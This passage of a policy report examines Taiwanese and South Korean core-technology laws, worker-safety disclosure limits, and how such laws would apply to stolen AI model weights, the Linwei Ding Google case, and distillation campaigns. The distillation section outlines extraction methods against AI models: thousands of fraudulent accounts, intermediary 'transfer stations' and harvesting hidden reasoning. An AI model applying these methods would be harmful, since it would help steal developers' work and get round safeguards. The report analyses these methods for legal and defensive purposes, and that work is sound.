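The firm advises foreign companies to check whether a South Korean applicant has ever been designated. Some will presumably decide that hiring a designated engineer isn't worth the legal risk. Legislators may have wanted to deter Chinese recruiters in this way, but the effect is the same for an engineer who hopes to work for an American or European company.

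### Keeping experienced engineers

Kwon Seo-ah, a reporter at the South Korean news site iNews24, wrote in a September 2026 column that contracts and designations expire, while engineers can remember how to run a process for much longer. Kim Hyung-jun, who heads a national semiconductor research programme, told Kwon that people used to leave with files and now leave with what they have memorised. Samsung and SK hynix have made it much harder to remove documents. But two factories with the same machines and settings can still get different yields, and only people who have run a production line know which step to check when something goes wrong.

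Kwon suggests keeping engineers with core skills in South Korean companies for longer. Employers often apply one retirement age to everyone, and many cut the pay of older staff in the years before they retire. They could exempt these engineers from both rules, or pay retired engineers to train younger ones. Forney reported that some companies had already given retirees ceremonial posts. Kwon doesn't expect better treatment alone to stop leaks, and there are no results yet to judge these suggestions by.

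The criminal cases give the idea some support. The researcher who leaked wafer polishing technology had missed a promotion, and the court that first sentenced Jeon doubted whether Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets. A company that pays an engineer a year's salary to stay away from competitors gets no work in return. Using the same money to employ the engineer for another year would at least keep their knowledge in use, although it would only postpone their departure.

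### Whether fewer engineers leave

Some experts say Chinese recruitment has slowed. Hui He, who leads research on China's semiconductor industry at the consultancy Omdia, told Rest of World that it has declined over the past three to five years because of tighter rules in the United States and Taiwan and a growing supply of Chinese chip engineers. Moon Dae-gyu, a professor of display engineering at Soonchunhyang University, told 김 that Chinese companies now hire fewer South Koreans because their own technology has improved. He said they still hire some, and sometimes find them through South Koreans who already work in China.

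In November 2026, however, the newspaper Edaily reported that Chinese chipmakers were aggressively recruiting experienced foreign engineers to close the technology gap.

These accounts may all be right. Chinese display makers now hold a large share of the market, with BOE second only to Samsung Display in flexible panels for phones, so they have less to learn from South Korean engineers. Chinese memory makers have more catching up to do, and they have more money than before. If this explanation is right, recruitment depends mainly on how much Chinese companies need foreign skills, and less on the legal limits.

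A better test would compare how often engineers leave for China when a restriction covers them and when it doesn't. Taiwan's three-year travel rule would suit this comparison because it doesn't cover researchers who do similar work on privately funded projects. Taiwan's investigators publish counts of raids and people questioned, which don't show how many engineers left.

One engineer's decision does suggest some deterrence. After Blue Ocean closed, another small chip design company approached an engineer who had worked there. He turned it down because he couldn't find out much about it and had decided to avoid start-ups that might have Chinese money behind them. He later joined an American company, after checking that it really was American.

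### Engineers who have done nothing wrong

The same decision shows a drawback of the campaign. A genuine Taiwanese start-up with few public records now looks suspicious to an experienced engineer and may find it harder to hire. The burden is heavier for people whom investigators summon. Vincent Huang, a lawyer in Taipei who has represented more than a dozen of them, said that some found it hard to prove they had no way of checking who was really funding their employer. An applicant can hardly be expected to see through a company that has fooled the authorities with a foreign registration and a Japanese representative.

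Hui He objects to the campaign as a whole. She says Chinese firms opened offices in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States because they needed products and markets, and that many Western and Taiwanese chip companies hire local staff in China. Beijing calls such recruitment a normal flow of talent. In 2022 a spokesperson for its Taiwan Affairs Office accused Taiwan's ruling party of "smearing and intimidating mainland enterprises in Taiwan".

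Taiwan's government replies that the hiring is part of a wider effort to get around international restrictions on China's chip industry. Its National Security Bureau reported in April 2026 that China uses "indirect channels" to recruit staff, steal technology and buy controlled goods. The concealment gives this claim some support, since a company with nothing to hide would normally apply under its own name. But Gongjin allegedly did apply and was turned away, so a company may hide its identity only because it expects a refusal, and hiding it doesn't show that the company's engineers passed on anyone's secrets.

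The main objection in South Korea is that non-compete contracts restrict the freedom to choose an occupation, and the courts have responded by limiting the contracts. In the Samsung Display case, the judges accepted a two-year ban for an engineer who had received a year's salary, and in the NAND case they shortened the period. An engineer with ten years' experience in one narrow field may still have few other possible employers while a ban lasts. Kwon favours protecting the technology but insists that changing jobs is not in itself a leak.

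### Samsung's workplace safety reports

South Korea's law also restricts what people may disclose about a factory, which led to a dispute over workers' health. Families of workers who had fallen ill at Samsung's chip plants needed reports on the chemicals used there and workers' exposure to them as evidence for compensation claims. Banolim, a group that supports sick semiconductor workers, helped the families seek the reports from the authorities. Samsung objected that the reports would reveal how it makes chips, and in 2018 experts advising the industry ministry found that they contained national core technology.

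A list of the chemicals used at each stage of production could help a competitor work out the process, but it may also be the only way for a worker with leukaemia to show what caused the disease.

In August 2019, South Korea's parliament added Article 9-2 to the Industrial Technology Protection Act, which bars public bodies from releasing information about national core technologies. According to Open Net Korea's *[Statement] The Court's Decision to Dismiss the Constitutional Complaint* (2024), a public body can release the information only if this would not harm national security or the economy. It must first hear the interested parties, obtain the consent of the industry minister and other relevant ministers, and put the matter to a committee.

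The exception lets the government say that the ban isn't absolute, but the test for granting it doesn't mention workers' health. The industry minister, whose ministry exists partly to protect these technologies, can also refuse consent. In its statement, the campaigners' committee says that public bodies in practice withhold everything connected with a core technology.

Two other provisions affect people who already have the information. Article 14 forbids people to use technical information obtained in a lawsuit for another purpose. For example, a lawyer who obtains a list of chemicals for a worker's compensation case could be committing a crime by passing it to a doctor who is studying illness among other workers, if the list includes protected industrial technology. Article 34 requires people who learn about industrial technology through certain official work, including handling information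 requests, to keep it confidential.

The amendment passed without opposition. Conservative legislators had introduced it, and the Democratic Party and the left-wing Justice Party voted for it. When campaigners complained, members of those two parties said they hadn't realised what the bill would do. In February 2020 fifteen legislators promised to correct it. Two years later parliament instead repeated the provisions in the Strategic Industries Act, and by January 2024 it had not amended the original.

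The campaigners' committee filed a constitutional complaint in March 2020, arguing that the provisions were too vague and violated the right to know, the rights to life and health, freedom of expression and academic freedom. The Constitutional Court dismissed the complaint in June 2023 without deciding whether the provisions were constitutional. It held that Article 9-2 doesn't injure anyone until a public body refuses to release information, and that the provisions on using and keeping information didn't apply to the complainants.

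The court narrowed Article 34 by explaining that the duty of confidentiality doesn't cover a person who merely requests and reads a document released by officials. It reasoned that officials check for confidential material before they release a document, so its contents are no longer secret afterwards. This protects families and journalists who receive a report from an official, but it doesn't help them obtain one.

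The ruling leaves room for another challenge from someone whose request a public body has refused, and the committee said it would look for such a case. As a simpler remedy, it proposed that parliament write into the Act the limits that the government's decree already places on whom the provisions on use and confidentiality cover. The court relied on those limits when it dismissed the complaint, but a later government could remove them by changing the decree. As of January 2024, parliament had not held a session on a bill to make this change. Legislators had proposed 20 amendments to the Act during the previous year, most of which would have increased the penalties or protected more technology.

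## Whether the two lists cover AI models and training methods

The heavier penalties protect an AI model only if one of the official lists covers it. As of December 2026, neither list appears to have an entry for models, training methods or training data. Taiwan lists the design of chips for AI computing, and South Korea lists the memory chips that AI computers need.

### Taiwan's entries

Lee and Li's *The Executive Yuan Publishes Amendment to the List of National Core Key Technologies* translates all 32 entries that took effect on 31 December 2024. Only Item 24, on the design of high-performance chips for AI computing, mentions AI, and it covers the chip but not the model that runs on it. Other entries cover more of the hardware, such as advanced packaging and the circuits that link several small chips together. Prosecutors could use Taiwan's National Security Act against an engineer who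 stole an AI chip design for use abroad, but not against one who stole a model.

The closest thing to AI software on the list is Item 32, which concerns greenhouses and fish farms. It protects "expert systems", an early form of AI that applies rules collected from specialists. Three other entries cover chip security, post-quantum cryptography and active network defence. They might protect some of the tools a developer uses to guard its weights, but not the weights themselves.

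The ten entries that later brought the list to 42 are harder to be sure about. An entry for AI models would probably have attracted attention, though, and there is no sign of one. SETN names AI among the fields in the November 2026 draft, but the proposed entry for AI chip substrates would explain that. Two of the other three additions concern satellites and drones, so any coverage of models would have to come from the fourth addition or the six existing entries that the council plans to change.

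Taiwan could add an entry for AI models fairly quickly. The Taipei Times reported that the council published a draft of the AI chip entry in early November 2024 and took comments for 14 days. The entry was in force by the end of December. Under Taiwan's designation rules, a permanent office also follows technical developments at home and abroad. Wu Cheng-wen, the council's head, has said changes to the list will follow the views of friendly countries such as the United States and Germany. If the United States began to treat model weights as a protected technology, Taiwan might well do the same.

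### South Korea's entries

South Korea's core list has 79 entries, and its known additions since 2021 range from image sensors to zinc smelting. The entry for self-driving cars probably comes closest to AI software, because a car needs software to interpret what its cameras and lidar detect. But that entry is about driving, so it wouldn't cover a language model.

The separate list of strategic technologies covers chips, displays, batteries, biotechnology, robotics and defence, according to Shin & Kim. Software that controls a robot might qualify, depending on the wording of the robotics entry, but a general AI model would not. The government doesn't seem to have proposed adding models to either list. Intelligence officials named AI when they supported the new foreign espionage offence, but that offence protects state secrets, and lawyers disagree about whether a company's technology can be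 a state secret.

A developer may also be able to use the lower category of "advanced technology", which the industry minister designates under the Industrial Development Act. A company can apply for a certificate that its technology belongs to this category. The Industrial Technology Protection Act then protects the technology from theft without requiring the company to get permission to export it. The company can also get tax reductions and cash grants.

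This category might suit an AI developer better than core status because it brings criminal penalties without the export rules. However, the three-year minimum sentence wouldn't apply. The ministry also revises the category only about every two or three years, so an AI method could become outdated before the ministry considered it.

In October 2025 South Korea's science ministry recognised an AI system for diagnosing heart disease as a "national strategic technology", according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Confirms 'AI Heart Disease Diagnosis Technology'* (2025). Despite the similar name, this recognition comes from a different ministry's scheme and doesn't put the system on either protective list. It does show that South Korean officials can assess a particular piece of AI software when they have a reason to.

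Both governments list the technologies in which their industries are strongest. Neither country has an AI developer that leads the world as TSMC and Samsung do in chips, so there has been less AI technology to protect. South Korea is now spending heavily to build one.

### South Korea's state-backed models

The science ministry runs a competition to develop South Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products build on. It gives the teams computing power and data, and eliminates some of them after each round. The third round began in September 2026 and ends in January 2027, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). The ministry plans to choose two final teams in February and support them until the end of 2027.

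A separate programme for more advanced models would invest about 4.7 trillion won (about $3.4 billion) of public money and seek a similar amount from private investors. The ministry hopes to invite applications in December 2026, once parliament approves the budget. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister, said that aiming to match the richest American companies was unrealistic but that coming close to China's best open models was possible. *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026) describes a more ambitious goal of surpassing the open models of China's Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

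State support doesn't put these models on a protective list. Unless the project's contracts add other protections, general trade secret law is probably their main protection, as it is for privately funded models.

If the industry minister listed the models as core technology, their holders would need approval to export them only if they had received a state research subsidy. Lawyers could dispute whether the existing support counts as one, because the competition provides computing power and data, and the newer programme would buy shares in developers. Putting the models on the strategic list would avoid this dispute, because every export of a strategic technology needs approval.

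**Published models.** The teams may want to publish their weights, as the Chinese developers they hope to catch up with have done. The weights would then no longer be secret, because anyone could download them. The developer can still keep some of the information behind the model secret, such as the training data, the code and records of failed experiments.

Listing published weights would therefore do little against theft, but in South Korea it could make publishing them difficult. The ministry defines exports broadly enough to include methods it doesn't name, which would probably cover posting the weights on a public website. A developer could then need one ministry's approval to release a model that another ministry had funded.

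Taiwan's list wouldn't create this problem, because the National Security Act punishes people who infringe a trade secret, and an owner who publishes its own weights doesn't infringe one. Other export rules might still apply to the owner. Chuang and Ke's *Taiwan expands control list on core tech exports to China* describes the entries more broadly, as technologies that nobody may transfer to China.

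### An engineer who copies the weights

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer copies the weights of an unreleased model onto a personal drive, resigns, and joins a privately owned AI company in Shanghai, where colleagues run the model the same week. The table applies the law as of December 2026 to this case, first in South Korea and then in Taiwan, assuming that neither country's list covers the weights.

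| Question | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applies? | The general trade secret law | The Trade Secrets Act |
| Are the weights a trade secret? | Yes, if the developer guarded them reasonably | Yes, on the same condition |
| What must prosecutors prove about the engineer's state of mind? | An aim of unjust profit or harm to the owner, and awareness that someone would use the file abroad | An aim of illicit gain or harm to the owner, and an intention to use the file abroad |
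| Does it matter who receives the file? | No | No |
| When is the crime complete? | At the latest when a new colleague receives the file | When the engineer copies the file without permission, if the intention already exists |
| What is the punishment? | Up to 15 years in prison or a fine of up to 1.5 billion won | 1 to 10 years in prison, with a possible fine of NT$3 million to NT$50 million |

Weights should easily meet the trade secret condition. They are valuable because rivals don't have them, and a developer that keeps them on restricted servers can show the court its logs and access rules.

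The engineer's state of mind would be harder to prove if the police stopped them at the airport and found no job offer or messages to a recruiter. Proving it would be much easier once the new employer had the file, but by then the theft would have succeeded.

Neither country's prosecutors would need to prove that the company in Shanghai ran the model. In South Korea, the Supreme Court now treats disclosing a secret and using it as separate crimes, and in Taiwan unauthorised copying can be enough.

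#### What a list entry would change

If South Korea listed the weights as core technology, the engineer would face at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won. Prosecutors would have to prove that the engineer knew the file would go abroad. A judge could still suspend a three-year term.

In Taiwan, the maximum sentence in this example would be ten years with or without a listing, because the company is private. A listing would raise the minimum from one year to three, which makes prison much more likely, and prosecutors would no longer have to prove that the engineer sought a gain or meant to harm the owner.

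The sentence in Taiwan would rise to between five and twelve years if the engineer acted for a company that the Chinese state controlled. Mao and colleagues describe acting for such a beneficiary as a "motive". On that reading, an engineer who believed the company was private might avoid the five-year minimum even if a state fund controlled it.

South Korea's foreign espionage offence would fit this case poorly, because a commercial model may not be a state secret and the engineer dealt only with a private company.

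The developer might also publish the same weights three months after the theft. The engineer would probably still be guilty, since the file was secret when the engineer copied it. But a judge might see little harm in giving one company a file that everyone could soon download, so the sentence could be light.

### An engineer who takes only remembered methods

Now suppose the engineer copies nothing. The engineer remembers the proportions of the developer's training data mix and a change to the training code that kept large training runs from failing. Both are useful to the new employer, and the engineer can explain them in a few minutes.

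Both countries would first have to decide whether this knowledge is a trade secret. The data proportions might qualify, since they resemble a recipe and the developer probably spent a lot on the experiments behind them. The code change is closer to what any experienced engineer learns by fixing problems. If other developers have found the same solution, it is probably general skill.

The crime would also begin later, because an engineer who resigns with knowledge in their head hasn't copied anything. It would begin only when the engineer told someone the method or used it, which would happen in an office in Shanghai, perhaps without any written record. The old employer might notice that the new company's models had improved, but the new company could have found the method itself, read about it or learned something through distillation.

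The maximum sentences are the same as for copied weights, but the developer's best protection would probably be a non-compete agreement, because a court can enforce one without deciding what the engineer revealed.

Listing training methods would do little to solve these problems of proof. A conviction would carry a minimum sentence of three years, even though it would depend on the least certain question in the case, which is whether an idea belongs to the employer or is part of the engineer's experience. Listing might affect hiring more than theft, since it can help an employer enforce a non-compete contract, as in the case of the two NAND designers who left Samsung.

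### Why a chip entry is easier to write

Taiwan's entry for chip processes of 14 nanometres and below works fairly well because a smaller number usually means a more advanced process. Chip processes also take years to develop and stay valuable for years, so yearly updates are usually enough.

AI has no number that works as well. The amount of computing used in training is the most obvious candidate, because a developer can look it up in its own records. But better methods keep reducing the computing needed for the same performance. At the rate seen from 2012 to 2023, performance that takes 100 units of computing today would take 50 units in eight months and 12.5 units in two years. A fixed threshold would therefore miss later models that are just as capable. It would also cover many ordinary models as developers spend more on computing.

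A test score has different problems. Developers can train a model to do well on a particular test, and a score that only the best model reaches this year may be common next year.

The threshold could instead rise as leading models improve. South Korea's model competition asks teams to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading models from the previous six months. That standard can work for allocating computing power, although even there Ryu called it vague and said experts were discussing a more specific goal for the new programme. It would work badly in a criminal law, because an engineer can't be expected to know how a secret model compares with every rival's latest release, and South Korea's Constitutional Court has already struck down one penalty clause in this area for being unclear.

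A precise entry for a training method could also reveal the secret it was meant to protect. A competitor can't learn how TSMC makes its chips from "14 nanometres and below", but it might learn most of what it needed from an entry that named a new way of training a model. Taiwan publishes its drafts for comment, so competitors could read such an entry before it took effect. A broader phrase such as "advanced training methods" would reveal nothing, but it would leave researchers unsure what they may say in a job interview.

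Some AI insights are thought to give an advantage for only a few weeks, which is less than even the two months between Taiwan's draft and final notices. Listing methods one at a time therefore seems impractical, even if the committees work quickly.

### What an AI entry could say

A workable entry would describe files and records instead of ideas. It might read:

*The unpublished weights of an AI model trained with more than a stated amount of computing, any unpublished model derived from it, and the code, settings and logs needed to reproduce its training, for up to three years after training ends.*

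Because the entry covers only "unpublished" models, a model leaves the list when its developer releases it, and nobody has to ask a committee to remove it. That wording wouldn't by itself settle whether a South Korean developer needs approval to publish, so the entry or the export rules should state that no approval is needed. The three-year limit is adapted from South Korea's entry for self-driving cars, but it starts from a date in the developer's own records. Three years is probably longer than necessary, because newer models overtake older ones so quickly.

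The phrase about derived models covers models that the computing threshold alone would miss. A small model distilled from a large one can have much of the large one's ability even though its own training used little computing. A thief could also compress or retrain stolen weights and claim the result is a different model.

Including settings and logs in the entry would cover much of the know-how, since they record what the developer did and in what order. The entry would apply to an engineer who copied them, but not to one who remembered a few lessons from them. That distinction is clear, but it leaves out the knowledge that RAND's specialists worried about most, which people pass on in conversation or take to their next job.

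A government could try to cover that knowledge with a confidential register. Developers would describe particular methods, date each description and tell their staff which methods were on the register. Researchers would then know what the law covered, and a court could check that a method was registered before the alleged leak. But companies would be tempted to register everything, including common techniques, and the register would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. It is probably better to leave remembered methods to ordinary trade secret law and contracts, and to use the list for material that someone has to copy.

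## How the two laws would fare against known thefts of AI secrets

Neither list appears to cover AI models, so the closest test of the two laws is to apply them to the best-known disputes over AI secrets, which are American. The best documented is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, an engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres.

Ding copied technical files about those data centres to a personal online account. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the first indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), and more than 1,000 a year later, in the department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems for using graphics chips, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They could have helped a rival train and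 run large models, but they apparently didn't include a model.

### How the copying went unnoticed

Google already had many of the protections that South Korea requires of companies with core technology. Staff signed confidentiality agreements, guards and badge readers controlled entry to the buildings, and only employees who needed the most sensitive files could open them. A monitoring system recorded certain transfers out of the network. Google also compared where employees logged in with where they had scanned their badges, and limited network access for staff travelling to China.

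According to the indictment, Ding avoided immediate detection by copying text from the files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading the PDFs. He began uploading on 21 May 2022. In June the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding met investors for Rongshu in China, where he stayed from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company. Another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

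Google first noticed Ding's uploads after he added more files on 2 December 2023. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which were 19 months old. The FBI made its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

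Google's logs contained evidence of the theft long before anyone recognised it. Checking the logs it already had on employees with access to the most valuable files would probably have helped more than recording more data.

### The charge that failed

US federal law has two main trade secret offences. Ordinary theft carries up to ten years in prison for each count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled before the trial that the foreign government doesn't have to have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

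In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of espionage and seven of theft. On 20 August Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and kept those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international standard in computing power. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* adds that he intended to benefit two state-controlled entities. But Ding applied to the programme in late 2023. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to find that Ding meant to help the Chinese state when he uploaded files that spring, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage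 charges*. Chhabria thought even the later evidence suggested only that Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

Ding's clumsiness also helped him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) concludes that timing and even a thief's ineptitude can undermine proof that a theft was meant for a foreign government.

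On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The restitution equals about 13 months of the salary Rongshu had offered. Ding was also fined $2,500 according to Miller, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

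### What Taiwan and South Korea could have charged

If Ding did the same to a Taiwanese company today, the files on chip design would probably fall under Taiwan's entry for AI computing chips, though the data centre software might not. An economic espionage charge would have the same weakness as the American one, because prosecutors would have to connect the theft to the Chinese state.

Taiwan's other core technology offence fits Ding's case much better, since it requires only intent to use the secret abroad. In June 2026 Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The minimum sentence for this offence is three years, about three times what Ding received. US law has no offence between ordinary theft and espionage for a state, and neither carries a minimum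 prison term.

Ding's false statement about deleting the files could have led to another charge, because Taiwan and South Korea both punish people who keep protected files after the owner demands their deletion. This offence would have happened in December 2023, when the evidence of Ding's interest in government money was stronger than at the time of the uploads.

At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents he copied weren't trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The same defence would be available in Taiwan, where a listed technology must also be a trade secret. It would be less useful under South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act, but only if the technology was on an official list. Otherwise prosecutors would need the general trade secret law, which has no three-year minimum sentence.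 South Korean judges have also often suspended the sentences of people with no criminal record.

South Korea's duty to report suspected leaks might have made more difference than its penalties. Google questioned Ding on 8 December and seems to have accepted his explanation. He downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after that, less than two weeks before he resigned. Investigators with the power to search his accounts could have found his earlier uploads before the download. But Google might have decided that an employee saving samples of his work wasn't a leak worth reporting, and the maximum fine for failing to report one is only about $7,000.

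Taiwan's travel rule would not have applied, because it covers only government-funded research. A broader rule would have required Ding to ask permission before spending five months in China. If Google had seen his application, it could have discovered that his badge was being scanned while he was away. But an official would have had no obvious reason to refuse him, since he could have said he was visiting family.

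Company liability would have achieved little, because the company that stood to gain most was Ding's own start-up in Shanghai. A court in Taiwan or South Korea could have fined it but might never have collected the money.

### Sanctions on the recipients

Sanctions are another way to penalise recipients abroad. In October 2026 the US government imposed them on five Chinese entities connected to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). The five are Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three related funds and companies (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

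The sanctions come from the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which took effect in January 2023 and covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. Once the government identifies such an entity, the president must impose at least five penalties from a list that includes freezing its property, according to the statute's text on the government site GovInfo. The government first used the law in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The firm says that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people who benefit from a theft are overseas.

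Sanctions don't require a trial or the recipient's presence in the country, and losing American investors could hurt MiraclePlus far more than Ding's fine hurts him. The same features make sanctions less fair. MiraclePlus invested in Zhisuan for a 7% stake, but the first indictment doesn't allege that it knew about the stolen files. The sanctions also came more than two and a half years after Ding's arrest, when Zhisuan had probably lost any chance of using the files to build a supercomputer.

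### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

Most researchers who leave an AI company go to another one in the same country. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over employees who had moved there, accusing OpenAI of taking source code and other confidential information. After a judge dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026, xAI focused on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted to learn about the reinforcement learning and other methods used late in training its Grok 4 model.

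On 15 June Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). She found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed it. She wrote that asking candidates about their earlier work is routine, and that the opposite ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

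Taiwan's core technology offences wouldn't cover a move like this, because both companies are American and the secrets would stay in the country. In South Korea, placing a technology on the core list doesn't increase the penalty for domestic theft. Prosecutors there could bring a lesser charge against recipients who were grossly negligent about where a technology came from. An AI company facing that risk might stop asking candidates for details of their work, making it harder for good researchers to show what they can do.

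A state investigation might have uncovered evidence that xAI couldn't obtain, such as internal messages about Li's presentation. It might equally have confirmed that there was nothing to find. Using police powers on behalf of one competitor against another is also more awkward than investigating a foreign government.

Contracts that ban employees from joining competitors would help AI companies less than they helped Samsung in South Korea, where the Suwon court enforced them. California, where many leading AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce such bans. A list of core technologies couldn't make a void contract enforceable, so California would also have to change its employment law.

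### Distillation without an insider

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could reach, so the company had to look for patterns across accounts.

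The US government made a broader accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The three agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. They describe a grey market of intermediaries, called "transfer stations", that pass on requests and hide their origin. They also say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

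The agencies give little public evidence for these claims, and some details are odd. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models. Their list of models that Moonshot used also includes one that OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems make it hard to judge how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation, but they don't disprove the main accusation, which Anthropic's account supports.

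The two core technology laws would be a poor fit even if every detail were correct. A company can't easily call an answer secret after selling it to a customer. Prosecutors would have a better argument about a model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps that some developers don't show users. The agencies say Chinese companies have extracted this reasoning. Obtaining it through false accounts might count as fraud or "other improper means" in Taiwan, and South Korea's law on listed technology also covers deception. A court would still have to decide whether the reasoning was part of the protected technology, and the likely defendants would be companies in China.

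Some distillation involves no deception of the developer. A company can buy records of other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as much harder to stop than direct attacks. The people who sell their conversations may be breaking the developer's terms of use, but the buyer never agreed to them. Distillation is also a normal way for a company to make smaller versions of its own models. Fortune (2026) noted that the February dispute was partly about which distillation is fraud and which is standard industry practice.

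#### A list of attackers

A bill in the US Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, takes almost the opposite approach to South Korea and Taiwan. It would create a public list of foreign organisations that extract capabilities from American models. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says the government could sanction them or add them to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It apparently had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

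A list of attackers avoids having to describe an AI method precisely without revealing it. The government has to identify who took something, and it can update the list as new cases appear. But an accused company would want to see the evidence, and the definition of an attack would have to leave room for ordinary research. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports action because existing trade secret and computer fraud laws are probably not enough, but warns that the bill needs changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

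Developers can also respond without a new law. The three agencies advise them to look for suspicious patterns of use, share information with cloud companies, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm honest customers whom the company mistakes for distillers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a feature that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. Such measures can take effect before a rival has collected enough answers to train a model.

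### Reasons to adopt such a law for AI

Ding's sentence gives supporters of tougher laws their clearest example. Craig Missakian, the US attorney whose office prosecuted him, said the jury's verdict sent a "clear message" that such thefts would not go unpunished. The judge's sentence of less than a year in prison made that message much less clear. With a list of protected technologies and a three-year minimum sentence, employees would know in advance which thefts the state considers most serious.

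It is uncertain, however, how much a minimum prison term would deter theft. Ding apparently expected not to be caught, and he went undetected for 19 months. A longer sentence matters less to someone who thinks detection is unlikely, so a minimum term would work best alongside better monitoring. It would also apply to people who steal little of value, unless the entry on the list of protected technologies was narrow.

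The case for state help for victims of theft is stronger for small AI companies than for large ones. A start-up can't search a former employee's home or ask an intelligence agency about a foreign investor. South Korean investigators have found thefts that the victims may never have discovered on their own. But American agencies already investigate AI thefts without a list of core technologies. The White House has also promised to share intelligence about distillation with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

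Supporters also want to penalize companies that receive stolen secrets. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) calls for a stronger response to Chinese developers after the release of Kimi K3. Taiwan fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary, but the subsidiary had offices in Taiwan and a major customer to lose. An AI company with no presence in the victim's country has less to fear from a fine, so sanctions or limits on its access to chips and investors would probably matter more.

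The Ding case is the strongest support for earlier reporting. A company's own investigators may see only part of a theft, and a duty to report would bring in people with wider powers while a suspect is still in the country. The duty would work only if the law made clear when it applies, because AI developers would otherwise report either every unusual upload or almost nothing.

### Reasons against adopting one

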